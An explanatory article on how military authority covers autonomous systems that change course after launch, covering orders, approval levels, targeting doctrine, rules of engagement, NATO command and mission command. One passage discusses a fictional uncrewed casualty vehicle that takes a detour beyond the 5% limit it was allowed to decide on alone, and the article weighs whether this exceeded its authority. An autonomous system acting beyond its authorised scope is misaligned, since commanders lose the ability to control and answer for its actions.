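# When autonomous military systems depart from approved plans: what their authorisation covers

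## Plans, orders and autonomous systems: the basic ideas

Armed forces use a growing number of autonomous systems, meaning aircraft, vehicles, vessels and weapons that carry out part of a task without an operator steering them. Like crews and infantry sections, these systems work under a commander's orders and plans the commander has approved. They can also change what they are doing after launch, for example by taking a different route, arriving late or, in the case of some weapons, striking something their operators never had in mind. Someone must then be able to tell whether the commander's approval covered the change.

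Suppose a squadron commander sends an unarmed, uncrewed aircraft to search a marked area and leave by a set corridor to the north, a lane of airspace that other users keep clear. Halfway through the search, friendly artillery starts firing across the corridor and the air controllers close it. Software on board picks another corridor, to the east, and the aircraft returns that way, undamaged and a few minutes late. Nobody approved the change during the flight. It was authorised if the order written the day before allowed the aircraft to use any open corridor, but not if the commander had ordered it to circle and wait. The flight path would be the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from it whether the change was authorised.

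### Command, plans and orders

Authority in an armed force runs down a chain of command, the line of commanders from the national leadership to the person in charge of a single crew. Each commander takes tasks and limits from the one above and passes on narrower ones. For example, company commanders draw on their battalion's operation order to write their own orders, adding detail for their own troops. No commander can pass down more authority than they hold. If brigade headquarters has reserved the eastern airspace for someone else, the squadron commander has no authority to give the aircraft the eastern corridor, even if the squadron's order does so. A US presidential memorandum of June 2026 calls for Pentagon rules under which autonomous weapons respect the chain of command and operational authorities, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026).

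A plan differs from an order, although the two documents can look much alike. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) treats a plan as an account of how actions and resources will achieve objectives. A plan is approved when a competent commander or official accepts it, but approval does not start the operation. NATO's planning policy lists approval and execution as separate steps, along with review, revision and cancellation. An order directs particular people to do particular things, and it commonly states when or on what condition it takes effect. Forces begin an operation on an execute order. A commander who later needs to change part of an order issues a fragmentary order, which contains only the changes.

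NATO also expects commanders and staffs to keep revising a plan after issuing it, because circumstances and the enemy change. People on the radio net hear about the revisions, but an aircraft out of contact still carries the version it was loaded with.

The distinction between command and control matters more for machines than it usually does for people. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) takes it from Australian doctrine, in which a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and makes decisions and leads. Control is a narrower authority over part of what subordinate organisations do, for the purpose of carrying out orders. In the example, the squadron commander commands the search, while an operator at a ground station who steers the aircraft around a thunderstorm controls the aircraft.

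Software can take over steering but not accountability. Hepworth and colleagues would keep command with people and give the machine some control over execution, on the model of mission command, in which a commander sets the aim and limits and leaves the method to subordinates. Separating command from control also helps with lost link, the loss of communication between a system and its operators. When the link fails, the operator loses control, but the squadron commander still answers for the flight and can still cancel it, though the aircraft may not receive the order.

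### Three kinds of approval

When someone calls a military machine "approved", it is worth asking which approval they mean.

System approval determines whether an armed force may field a weapon at all. Mission approval determines whether a particular operation may proceed, with which forces, where and for how long. Engagement approval determines whether anyone may attack a particular target. The power to approve an engagement is called engagement authority, and forces assign it to a stated level of command, which can depend on the target. For example, they may let the crew decide on one type of target but reserve another for a general.

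The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) treats the fielding of a weapon separately from its use. Senior officials approve certain autonomous weapons before the armed forces field them. The people who authorise, direct or operate those weapons have their own duties under the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are directives from command on when, where and how force may be used. A missile battery can therefore have passed every review and be in the right place under a valid order while its crew still lacks authority to fire at a particular aircraft on its radar.

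Someone had to clear the search aircraft's model for service, and someone had to order the search. The aircraft needed no engagement approval because it was unarmed. If engineers added a missile, the armed version would need its own approval as a weapon, and an order to search would still not include permission to shoot.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both used to work on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon, divide the sequence a little differently in *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in October 2026. They separate the decision to start an operation, the targeting process within it, and the use of a specific weapon on a target. They class software that recommends targets as part of the targeting process, not as a weapon, because people then decide whether to go ahead.

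Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande take a different view of what counts as part of the weapon. In *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper from CSIS, a Washington research institute, they argue that software which assigns targets and determines when and what to strike meets the US definition of an autonomous weapon once no operator has to step in. They expect that to happen soon. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a person will still make a decision between the software's output and the attack. If nobody does, approval to field the software would in effect become approval to attack, without anyone having looked at the target.

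### What "autonomous" means

The Department of Defense sorts weapons by what the operator does about targets.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives the example of "fire and forget" guided missiles, which find their own way to a target that a person has picked. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not, so a weapon that an operator sends to find any tank of a given model is not semi-autonomous.

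Once someone has switched it on, an autonomous weapon system can pick targets and attack them "without further intervention by an operator". In an operator-supervised system, which is a type of autonomous weapon system, an operator can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The US Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a shipborne gun from the 1980s that shoots at incoming threats, fits that description when a sailor is standing by to halt it. Horowitz and Kahn observe that it can detect and fire faster than any human, which suggests that the sailor may be better able to prevent the next burst than to stop the current one.

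Examples without a supervisor are harder to find, and Russia's V2U drone is best taken as the nearest case. CSIS's account of it is somewhat inconsistent. Bondar and Mande call the drone fully autonomous and write that Russia is already fielding such systems, but they also write that no one has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a platform and that Russia has come closest. Hepworth and colleagues think it would be difficult to name any fully autonomous weapon that a force has deployed successfully.

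Many writers describe the same categories in terms of a "loop". The Congressional Research Service matches semi-autonomous weapons to a human in the loop, supervised ones to a human on the loop, and the rest to a human out of the loop. This shorthand is handy, but it presents supervised weapons as separate from autonomous ones, although the directive defines them as autonomous.

These labels all concern the choice of target and indicate very little about whether a system may change its route or timing. Under the American definitions, a weapon can decide when to fire and still be semi-autonomous, provided that an operator chose the target. The definition also covers missiles that lock on to a target only after launch. For those, the operator's choice depends on procedure. Crews time and aim the shot so that the intended target is probably the only one in view when the seeker switches on. If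 such a missile takes a longer route and arrives four minutes late, something else may have driven into view, and the missile may lock on to that instead, even though the rules class it as unable to choose a target.

International wording has a similar gap. On 4 September 2026, a United Nations group of governmental experts agreed to characterise a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that components that merely operate together may form a different combination from hour to hour, depending on which sensor supplies the data. Anyone asking what a commander approved would first have to establish which components made up the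 system at the time.

Turkey joined the consensus with a reservation that bears directly on the search aircraft. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate understood the text as allowing autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a human had authorised beforehand. This is one government's reading, but it is a sensible one to consider because it focuses on what someone permitted before launch rather than on the machine's abilities.

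The American definitions may change. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) noted in a letter to the Secretary of Defense that the June memorandum allowed 90 days to update the directive. That period ended in early September, and no revised text appears to be public.

### Adjustments and deviations

The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so none of its categories applies to the search aircraft. But an unarmed aircraft in the wrong corridor can collide with a helicopter, fly into friendly artillery fire or reveal an operation. Departures from plan are a problem for cargo vehicles and survey drones as well as weapons, so the terms used to describe them have to cover more than targeting.

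An *in-mission adjustment* is any change a system makes after launch to its route, timing, method or target. Many adjustments are trivial, and a plan may provide for them. A *deviation* is an adjustment that departs from the approved plan, whether or not anyone has authorised it. The *scope of authorisation* is everything the system may do without a fresh human decision. Commanders define much of this scope by approving limits, such as an area, a duration, a list of target types or a tolerated delay. An *unauthorised deviation* is a deviation outside that scope.

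The search flight can come out in four ways:

| What happens | Deviation? | Authorised? |
|---|---|---|
| The plan lists the eastern corridor as the alternative. The northern one closes and the aircraft goes east. | No | Yes |
| The plan names only the northern corridor, but the commander's order lets the aircraft use any open corridor in the squadron's airspace. It goes east, inside that airspace. | Yes | Yes |
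| The plan names only the northern corridor, and the commander has ordered the aircraft to circle and wait if it closes. The aircraft goes east. | Yes | No |
| The northern corridor stays open and the aircraft follows the plan exactly, but headquarters has cancelled the search. | No | No |

The aircraft flying under the open-corridor order departed from the plan but still did what its commander allowed. Saying that a system "deviated" should therefore not sound like an accusation, as it does in ordinary speech.

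Suppose headquarters withdraws a search order at two o'clock, while the link to the aircraft is down, and the aircraft flies the rest of its search exactly as planned. Software that compared its track with the plan would raise no alarm, even though the authority for the flight ended at two o'clock. Whether anybody deserves blame is a separate question, and probably nobody does if the operators tried to reach the aircraft.

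An unauthorised deviation is also different from an *unintended engagement*, the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. For example, a missile can fly its approved route to its approved coordinates, without deviating, and hit a bus that has just pulled up there.

Real orders are rarely as clear-cut as the table. Hepworth and colleagues describe a fictional case in which a commander sends an uncrewed ground vehicle to carry a wounded soldier to surgery. The commander picks a partly covered track and ranks concealment above speed. If leaving the route would add more than 5% to the expected travel time, the vehicle is to notify the commander and make a recommendation. Dry ground throws up dust, so the vehicle slows down, adding 2–3% to the travel time, and reports this. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round would add 7%. The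 vehicle asks for guidance, but the message fails in a communications dead zone, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. When it is partway round, the commander receives the notice and approves.

The vehicle was authorised to slow down, since the commander had put concealment first. It is less clear whether it was authorised to take the detour. Hepworth and colleagues treat 5% as the limit of what the vehicle could decide alone, and they call the detour originally unapproved. But the wording of the order requires the vehicle only to notify the commander and make a recommendation, not to wait for an answer. Read literally, the order obliged the vehicle to send a message, which it tried to do, and left it free to go on. On Hepworth and colleagues' reading, the vehicle exceeded its authority for the sake of the casualty. The commander's reply covers the rest of the journey on either reading,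 but it came too late to authorise leaving the track.

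## How authority for an operation is granted, changed and withdrawn

Armed forces try to prevent disputes like the one over the casualty vehicle's detour by recording who may do what, and from when. In the United States, authority for a joint operation, one involving more than one service, starts with the President and reaches the crews through a series of orders.

Suppose the government of a coastal country is losing control of its capital, where several hundred American citizens are stuck. The US commander for the region may have to evacuate them by sea. A militia holds a battery of anti-ship missiles on a headland above the harbour.

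### From guidance to an approved plan

Some of the planning would have happened years earlier. The President, the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the country's most senior officer, tell regional commanders which situations to plan for. The U.S. Army War College's *Campaign Planning Handbook* (2023) arranges this guidance in a hierarchy, with national strategies near the top and orders for particular operations further down. It repeats a caution from joint doctrine that the written guidance may lag behind what the President now wants, because leaders can change direction quickly but staffs update the documents on a cycle.

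The regional commander's staff analyse the task, draw up several courses of action, test them in wargames and compare them. The commander picks one, and the staff turn it into a detailed plan. Pentagon officials review the work along the way, and the Secretary, or a senior civilian acting for the Secretary, gives final approval to important plans.

The United States now has an approved plan for the evacuation, but nobody has permission to carry it out. The planners had to assume, for example, that the host government would consent and that a suitable ship would be within two days' sailing. Approval means the plan looks sound if those assumptions hold, and nobody can check them until the crisis comes. By then the President may prefer to charter airliners. The ships also have other work, and approving a plan does not release them from it.

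Many approved plans never lead to an operation. The War College handbook gives the example of DOWNFALL, the 25-page plan for invading Japan that General Douglas MacArthur issued in May 1945. President Truman approved the first landing that June, but Japan surrendered in August, before any troops landed under the plan.

### From warning order to execute order

When a crisis comes, the Pentagon issues a series of orders. *Joint Planning* sets out the standard sequence, and its newest public edition appears to date from December 2020. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publications Planning Series* page presents it as the keystone document for joint planning, but describes joint doctrine as official advice and the commander's judgement as "paramount in all situations". A commander can therefore set aside a recommended planning step, but doctrine does not give the commander authority that the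 Secretary has withheld.

| Order | What it permits | Who must approve it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning order | The regional commander's staff develop courses of action and send an assessment to Washington. | The Chairman can issue it. The Secretary must approve it if it also moves forces or readies them to move. |
| Planning order | Staffs begin detailed planning for the course of action that they expect the President or Secretary to choose. | The Chairman can issue it. |
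| Alert order | Staffs complete detailed planning for the course of action that the President or Secretary has chosen. | The Secretary |
| Deployment order | Units move into the region. | The Secretary |
| Execute order | Forces begin the operation. | The President or the Secretary |

An alert order does not authorise anyone to carry out the chosen course of action. The ships could be waiting off the coast under a deployment order, with the marines aboard and the detailed plan finished, and their commanders would still have no authority to enter the harbour.

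The Chairman signs and sends many of these messages but does not command the forces that receive them. Command runs from the President to the Secretary and then to the regional commander, and the Chairman passes on orders for the President and the Secretary. Recent orders may carry the heading "Department of War", which President Trump made a secondary title for the Department of Defense in September 2025. The change is largely symbolic, according to *Executive Orders* (2025), a guide from Military.com.

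Leaders can skip steps when time is short and can give the first order by voice. *Ode To The EXORD* (Auchenbach, 2025), a CSIS report on execute orders, describes how staff then turn the spoken decision into a written order, which the Secretary issues through the Chairman. But former Pentagon officials acknowledged that people in several administrations had avoided writing down verbal orders, either to escape congressional oversight or to avoid seeming to endorse a departure from the defence strategy. Without a written order, an investigator would have no text to compare with an aircraft's behaviour.

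A written execute order usually follows the five-paragraph military format: situation, mission, execution, administration, and command and signal. As Auchenbach explains, the Secretary uses it to name the responsible commander and to set out what the forces must and must not do, and any permissions that differ from the standing rules of engagement. The Secretary can also approve some actions in advance, if planners can identify the circumstances and thresholds. The regional commander then writes operation orders for the forces below, whose headquarters write tasking orders for individual units.

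For the evacuation, the Secretary might authorise ships to enter the country's waters from six o'clock on Thursday morning but forbid landings outside the harbour district. The Secretary might also let aircraft take off but require pilots to get the regional commander's approval before attacking the missile battery.

### How a target reaches a pilot

US doctrine describes targeting as a cycle with six phases. The commander sets objectives and guidance. Staff then identify and rank targets, work out which weapons or other means would have the intended effect, and ask the commander to decide and assign forces. The units plan and fly their missions, and analysts assess the results to inform the next cycle. The latest public editions of this doctrine appear to be *Joint Targeting*, from September 2018, and *Joint Air Operations*, from July 2019.

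Analysts studying the headland would record what the battery consists of, why it matters and what stands near it. One of the headquarters, perhaps the naval one, would nominate the battery for attack. Staff would merge the nominations into a single ranked list for the operation's commander, or a deputy with delegated authority, to approve.

They would check two other lists. The no-strike list contains places that law or policy protects, such as a hospital behind the battery. The restricted target list contains valid targets on which commanders have placed conditions. For example, the city's power station could be on it because the commander is willing to cut the electricity for a night but not to destroy the generators. If militiamen started firing from the hospital, its protection might change, but someone with authority over the list, not a pilot on a planned strike, would have to decide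 whether to remove it. The pilot and the troops nearby would keep their right of self-defence.

The headquarters that runs the air operation turns the approved list into a daily air tasking order. A typical entry gives the type and number of aircraft, their call sign, the tanker they refuel from, the target, and when they should hit it. An accompanying document, the special instructions, applies to every flight and covers matters such as identification, radio procedures and what to do if the radio fails. A separate airspace control order lays out the corridors and closed areas.

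A pilot's permissions are therefore spread over several documents, which different people may amend at different times. When the air controllers closed the search aircraft's northern corridor, they restricted where the aircraft could fly without changing its tasking. Software that held the current tasking order but yesterday's airspace order would still direct the aircraft to the correct target, but by an outdated route.

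Producing one day's tasking order usually takes three or four days, so staff work on several at once. By the time the strike aircraft take off, the militia may have driven the launchers away. Air forces handle such changes through dynamic targeting, in which an operations centre finds the new target, fixes its position, tracks it, decides what to do about it, directs an attack and assesses the result.

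Suppose a drone finds one of the launchers on the coast road while the strike aircraft are 20 minutes away. Before diverting them, the duty officers have to confirm that it is the launcher, look for protected sites along the road, estimate the harm to civilians and clear the airspace. They also have to find the person who can approve the attack, who may not be the person who approved the strike on the headland. If the aircraft had been set aside to support the marines, the air commander would also need the marines' agreement. A controller would then pass the pilots the new target over a secure or authenticated channel.

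If the pilots spotted the launcher first, they would normally have to report it and wait. Their order directed them to a position on the headland, and the fact that the launcher is on the approved list does not settle whether attacking it on a road with traffic is acceptable. It would be different if their order had told them to patrol the road and attack any launchers they found.

### Rules of engagement and the power to approve an attack

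The rules of engagement apply to all of these missions. In the American system, standing rules cover all forces, and commanders add supplemental measures for a particular operation. The newest version with a public section appears to be that of June 2005. Under it, a commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic to accomplish the mission unless a supplemental measure restricts it or a higher authority has reserved the decision. Supplemental measures can also grant permission, and some need the Secretary's approval. A commander who finds the rules too restrictive requests a change through the chain of command and must follow the existing rules until the request is answered.

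None of this removes the right of self-defence. If the battery fired on the evacuation ships, their captains could fire back without waiting for an answer from Washington.

Commanders may also hold engagement authority at a high level for certain places or weapons, or for attacks likely to kill many civilians. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, air commanders needed approval from Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld for any strike they expected to kill more than 30 civilians. In July 2003, The New York Times reported that they had asked for more than 50 such strikes and that he had approved all of them. Commanders may have dropped other strikes rather than ask for his approval.

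A commander can delegate engagement authority with conditions, for example only for launchers on the headland and only until the last evacuation ship has left. Under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025), commanders who delegate their authority keep the responsibility, which is also consistent with American practice.

Approving an attack on one target differs from approving attacks on a class of targets because the approver can examine the single target first. A general who approves a strike on a specific missile launcher can study a photograph of it, ask about the houses nearby and choose an hour when the road is empty. If the general instead approves attacks on any coastal missile launcher within ten kilometres of a harbour, the approval covers a description and an area. Somebody else must later judge whether a particular truck fits the description and whether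 it is acceptable to hit it where it stands.

Armed forces already give people class permissions of this sort. When a sufficiently senior authority declares a force hostile, US troops may attack its members without first seeing a hostile act, but must still identify them correctly. Air defence units work under one of three settings. Under "weapons hold" they may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. Under "weapons tight" they may fire at aircraft positively identified as hostile, and under "weapons free" at any aircraft not positively identified as friendly. Moving from tight to free puts an airliner with a faulty transponder at much greater risk, because the unit no longer needs evidence that the aircraft is hostile before firing.

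The procedure for close air support, meaning air attacks near friendly troops, allows both kinds of permission. A controller with the troops can keep control of each attack, so the pilot must hear "cleared hot" before every weapon release. The controller can instead clear the pilot to engage, which allows several attacks within stated limits, such as vehicles on one stretch of road for the next 15 minutes. The controller can call an abort under either method. The second method is probably the closest human precedent for sending out a weapon that finds its own targets, but the pilot can usually ask about a doubtful vehicle.

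### How NATO shares authority with its members

NATO has to do all this with forces that belong to its member states. The North Atlantic Council, where the member governments decide by consensus, approves the strategic plan and later issues an execution directive. Under NATO's planning doctrine of June 2026, each headquarters below that level sends its plan up for approval, so that the tactical plans become part of the operational plan, which becomes part of the strategic plan.

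NATO approves support plans, such as those for transport and medical care, along with their parent plan. Authorisation to execute the parent plan automatically covers its support plans, so a supply convoy in a NATO evacuation would not need a separate political decision to start.

The Council also authorises the rules of engagement when it approves the operation plan. Commanders at any level can request a change through their chain of command, giving reasons, but NATO's operations doctrine of August 2025 leaves the decision with the Council. A NATO commander therefore has to wait for the member governments to decide, whereas a US commander can get some supplemental measures from the next headquarters up.

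Those governments never hand over their forces completely. They transfer authority under conditions that can include function, time and place, and their troops remain under what NATO calls the "full command" of the sending nation. The most common degrees of transferred authority are operational command and operational control, and the difference could decide whether a changed route is authorised. Under operational command, NATO's Supreme Allied Commander can use a unit throughout the assigned area of operations. Under operational control, the commander can use it only within the plan the Council approved, and normally cannot split it up. If a frigate chases a smuggler into a bay inside the area of operations but outside the plan, the move may be authorised under operational command but not under operational control. NATO warns its planners that officers from different countries may understand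 such terms differently, and refers them to the agreed definitions.

Governments can also attach national caveats, which are restrictions on what their own forces may do. NATO accepts these as a consequence of national law and policy, such as some countries' bans on using deadly force to protect property. It asks contingents to declare their caveats early so that commanders can plan around them. Countries may also add to the common doctrine. Britain publishes its own version of *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2017) with national elements added, and last updated that version in January 2026.

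National caveats limited what some aircraft could do over Libya in 2011. Dutch F-16s helped enforce the no-fly zone but, unlike Danish and Norwegian F-16s, did not attack targets on the ground. Whether a controller could send the nearest jet against a tank would therefore have depended on which country owned it. Allied air operations centres usually include national representatives, known as red card holders, who can refuse a target on their government's behalf. If several countries used the same type of autonomous aircraft, each aircraft would need to be programmed with its owner's caveats as well as the common rules, and engineers would have to check one country's settings before copying them to another's aircraft.

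### How authority changes or ends

Commanders usually change an operation by fragmentary order. If the harbour becomes too dangerous, for example, the regional commander might use one to move the pick-up point to a beach eight kilometres south. The order is short and quick to send, but recipients have to read it together with the original order and any earlier changes, so a ship's crew that missed the second change may misunderstand the third.

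The regional commander may also lack the authority to make this change, because the Secretary forbade landings outside the harbour district. If the beach is outside that district, the regional commander needs to have the execute order changed first, even if the new location is a sensible one.

Authority can also expire. An air tasking order normally covers one day, and a commander may delegate engagement authority for a few hours. The United Nations Security Council ended its authorisation for the use of force in Libya at 23:59 local time on 31 October 2011, and NATO ended its operation at the same time. Norway had already withdrawn its aircraft at the start of August, three months before the mandate ended.

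Execute orders can last much longer. Auchenbach argues that the Pentagon lets missions accumulate without deliberately ending them, and that people resist revising the orders because they fear civilian officials will reduce their authorities. Outdated orders may then leave commanders to make strategic decisions without proper guidance. Auchenbach proposes annual reviews and sunset clauses, which would end an order on a set date unless someone renewed it. The proposal makes sense for a patrol that has gone on for ten years, but less so for an evacuation, where the order might expire with people still on the beach. Commanders there would probably do better to tie the end to an event, such as the last ship's departure.

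A cease-fire ends most attacks across a whole force, usually from a stated time, because the order takes time to reach everyone. Negotiators signed the Korean armistice at ten in the morning on 27 July 1953, and it took effect twelve hours later, so gunners on both sides could still fire under their orders that afternoon. Troops keep their right of self-defence after a cease-fire, so a unit that shoots the next day has not necessarily broken the cease-fire.

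An abort stops an attack or mission already under way, and a recall brings the forces back. The law also obliges attackers to call off an attack in certain circumstances, whatever their orders. How much an abort can achieve depends on what has already left the aircraft or launcher. American air defence units have separate commands depending on whether missiles already in flight must also be stopped. "Cease fire" tells a unit to stop shooting but keep tracking the target, and missiles in flight may continue towards it. "Hold fire" is an emergency order to stop shooting and also to stop missiles in flight from intercepting, if technically possible. A commander who says "stop" instead of using the right term may leave the crew unsure whether to destroy a missile in flight.

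Superiors can also take authority back from a particular commander. In NATO's system, a higher commander can always modify the conditions of a delegation and can "regain" the authority before the task is finished. Relieving a commander goes further, because it removes the person from the post. Orders the commander has already issued normally stay in force until a successor changes them. When President Obama replaced General Stanley McChrystal as commander in Afghanistan in June 2010, troops kept working under McChrystal's July 2009 tactical directive, which limited air strikes on houses, until General David Petraeus issued a new one in August. Any orders a commander issues after being relieved have no authority, even if they arrive on the correct frequency and the recipient recognises the voice.

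### Units that have not received the change

All of these methods depend on the message getting through. Headquarters therefore ask units to acknowledge important orders. They also arrange several means of communication in advance, such as satellite, radio and messenger, and agree the sequence for trying them. If a ship has not acknowledged the new pick-up point, the staff should assume that it is still heading for the harbour. They might send a helicopter to find it, and they would keep friendly artillery from firing into the harbour.

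Under military doctrine, a unit that loses contact should generally keep trying to restore it and meanwhile follow its last valid order in light of the commander's intent, which may give it some freedom to depart from the details. Aircrews have more exact rules for radio failure. Their special instructions specify whether to continue and which route and height to fly home, so that their own side's air defences do not shoot at them.

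US air defence doctrine has long used the term "autonomous operation" for a unit that has lost all communication with higher headquarters. The unit's commander then takes full responsibility for controlling the weapons and engaging hostile targets. The commander can make more decisions without asking permission, but the rules of engagement still apply. Headquarters can decide beforehand that units must switch to a more restrictive weapons setting when they lose contact.

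During the Cold War, the US Strategic Air Command could launch its nuclear bombers on a warning of attack because the crews had orders to turn back at a set point unless they received an authenticated message to proceed. Headquarters therefore did not have to reach every bomber to prevent an attack. But an enemy who jammed the radio could have turned back a bomber whose attack the President had ordered. A similar rule would work badly for the evacuation ships, because a broken antenna could leave several hundred people on the quay.

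People can go on following their last order for a very long time. The Japanese army sent Lieutenant Hiroo Onoda to the Philippine island of Lubang in December 1944 with orders not to surrender. Japan surrendered the following year, but Onoda took the leaflets announcing it for an enemy trick. He and his companions are thought to have killed about thirty islanders over the years. He surrendered in March 1974, after the Japanese government found his former superior, Major Yoshimi Taniguchi, by then a bookseller, and flew him to the island to read out an order ending Onoda's duties.

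## How doctrine treats people who depart from the plan

Lieutenant Onoda kept following his orders for decades after they stopped serving any purpose. Most Western armies train their officers to notice when an order no longer fits the situation and to change what they are doing, if necessary without asking first. This training is based on mission command, which can give people broad authorisation but depends on conditions that armies do not always meet.

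### From Prussia to NATO

Napoleon defeated the Prussian army at Jena in October 1806. Over the following decades, Prussian reformers came to think that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did, and would respond faster if they could act on what they saw. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the general staff in 1857, favoured short orders that gave the main objective and each subordinate's mission but left the tactics to the subordinates. He thought a commander who kept intervening took over other people's work and ended up with more than one person could do.

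The German army wrote this approach into its regulations in 1888, and it became known as *Auftragstaktik*, or roughly "mission tactics". According to the U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019), it required leaders to adapt to what they personally saw, "even if their decisions violated previous guidance or directives". American regulations of 1905 similarly advised officers to avoid detailed instructions if an order would take a long time to arrive, or if its author could not foresee the conditions the recipient would face.

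The US Army now defines mission command as an approach that "empowers subordinate decision making and decentralized execution appropriate to the situation". The last four words give commanders a good deal of discretion over how much freedom to allow. Commanders tend to keep tight control of a river crossing or a helicopter assault, where several units have to act within minutes of one another, and to loosen it for a pursuit. They also consider the unit's training, their trust in its leaders and how clear the legal position is.

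The British Army adopted mission command in the 1980s, largely at the urging of General Sir Nigel Bagnall. British doctrine emphasises that subordinates should understand what the commander intends and where they fit into the plan, and should have the resources and freedom to do their part. British officers also learn to ask, when they study an order, whether the situation has changed since the commander gave it. Under Australian doctrine, the superior states the result, the task, the resources and any constraints, and the subordinate decides how to achieve the result. NATO has made mission command its common approach, although national caveats still bind each country's troops.

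Practice varies more than these texts suggest. Eitan Shamir compared the American, British and Israeli armies in *Transforming Command* (2011) and found a gap between doctrine and practice in each. The U.S. Army acknowledged in 2019 that it had been using "mission command" for a philosophy, a group of staff tasks and a system, which had left its leaders with different expectations. Live video from drones has also made it easier for a general to direct a platoon. A British captain attached to an American brigade would be wise to ask how much freedom the brigade commander means to give.

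### What a commander's intent contains

The commander's intent is the part of an order that should still be useful when the rest no longer fits the situation. It states why the operation is taking place and the situation the commander wants at the end. It may also list key tasks that the force as a whole must do, such as keeping a particular road open.

The U.S. Army tells commanders to write the intent themselves, keep it to a short paragraph and deliver it in person if they can. Soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it, because they may need it when they cannot reach anybody. Field Marshal William Slim, who led the British-Indian army that retook Burma in the Second World War, recalled that he never wrote an operation order himself but always drafted the paragraph on intention.

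An interim U.S. Army manual from 2006 gives two examples that show what a stated purpose can add to an order. In the first, a brigade has orders to secure Objective Bravo so that the enemy cannot cross the Blue River. If the enemy heads for a ford two kilometres west of Bravo, the brigade's units know that they should tell headquarters and move quickly to block the ford, although nobody has ordered them there. In the second, a regiment has orders to seize an airport, with no reason given. The regiment cannot tell whether the commander wants to use the airfield or only to keep the enemy from using it, so it does not know whether blowing holes in the runway would complete the mission or ruin it.

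Commanders also need to know whether subordinates have understood them. In April 1864, during the American Civil War, General Ulysses Grant told General William Sherman to break up the Confederate army under Joseph Johnston and do as much damage as possible to the enemy's war resources. Grant left the method to Sherman but asked to see a plan. Sherman's reply repeated the aim and added that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against the other Union armies. Grant had not explicitly told him to do this, but it followed from Grant's wish for all the armies to work together. US units now check this understanding with a "backbrief", in which subordinates explain to the commander how they plan to carry out the order.

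A commander's intent sets a goal more clearly than it rules out ways of reaching it. If the intent is to stop the enemy from crossing the Blue River, blowing up a dam might achieve that, but it could flood a town. In practice, many of the limits on a subordinate's initiative come from other rules, including the law of war, the rules of engagement and the boundaries that keep neighbouring units from shooting at each other, although the U.S. Army describes the intent as defining those limits. A subordinate has to follow all of these rules as well as serve the intent.

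### Acting on the intent

American doctrine calls the proper use of this freedom *disciplined initiative*. Soldiers follow their orders and the plan until they realise that these no longer suit the situation. The U.S. Army writes that subordinates are "required, not just permitted" to use their initiative when orders no longer apply, or when a threat or an opportunity appears.

Suppose a marine lieutenant in the evacuation has orders to hold a bridge so that buses can carry Americans from a hotel to the harbour. The company commander's intent is to get everyone to the quay before dark without starting a fight. At three in the afternoon the bridge collapses, and the bus drivers turn on to an unguarded canal road.

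The lieutenant has to decide whether the order to hold the bridge still applies. It does not, because the bridge has collapsed and holding it protects nobody. If the bridge were still standing and the lieutenant simply thought the canal road was easier to patrol, the order would still apply.

The lieutenant then works out that the intent requires protecting the buses on their new route. Subordinates have to consider at least whether an action would further the higher commander's intent and whether its benefits outweigh the risk of disrupting coordination across the wider operation. If another platoon is counting on the marines at the bridge to cover its flank, it might be better to leave a squad there.

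If there is time, the lieutenant should call the company commander, describe the situation and recommend a move. The U.S. Army wants subordinates, as far as possible, to report what they intend to do and then do it unless the commander forbids it. If the radio is dead, or the buses will reach the canal road before an answer could come, the lieutenant must act without waiting for one. If unsure whether to call first, the lieutenant should act, provided the action is within the commander's intent.

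The constraints still apply. If the Secretary's execute order confines ground troops to the harbour district and the canal road runs outside it, the company commander's intent cannot authorise the move. The platoon could wait where the road enters the district and keep trying the radio.

If the road is inside the district and the platoon moves, the lieutenant reports as soon as a radio works. The company commander can then warn helicopter crews and neighbouring platoons, send help or order the marines back.

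Under these rules, a human driver would have had a good case for taking the detour that Hepworth and colleagues' casualty vehicle took, if the detour kept the vehicle reasonably well hidden. Whether a machine should have the same latitude is a separate question.

### How a headquarters sorts the differences

The lieutenant is responsible for one platoon, but the headquarters above has to keep the whole operation together. Its staff constantly compare what is happening with what the plan assumed, and the U.S. Army calls any difference between the two a *variance*.

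A variance is in the situation, while a deviation is in what the unit does. The closing of the northern corridor was a variance, whatever the search aircraft did next. A unit can also deviate without any variance, for example by misreading a map.

The U.S. Army's *FM 5-0* (2010), a manual on planning and running operations, sorts variances by their size and by whether the planners foresaw them. The table applies these categories to the evacuation.

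| Variance | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Small, and within acceptable limits | The first ship arrives 15 minutes late, and the buses can wait. | Carry on with the planned actions. |
| Foreseen in the plan | A wreck blocks the harbour entrance, and the planners have prepared an option, called a branch, for using a ferry pier nearby. | Carry out the branch, with a fragmentary order to start it. |
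| Unforeseen opportunity | The militia abandons the headland, so the ships could finish a day early. | The commander changes the order, usually by fragmentary order. |
| Unforeseen threat | A large crowd blocks the road from the hotel. | The commander changes the order, usually by fragmentary order. |
| Too extreme for the plan to cope with | The host government falls, and its successor orders all foreign ships to leave. | The commander and staff rethink the problem and make a new plan. |

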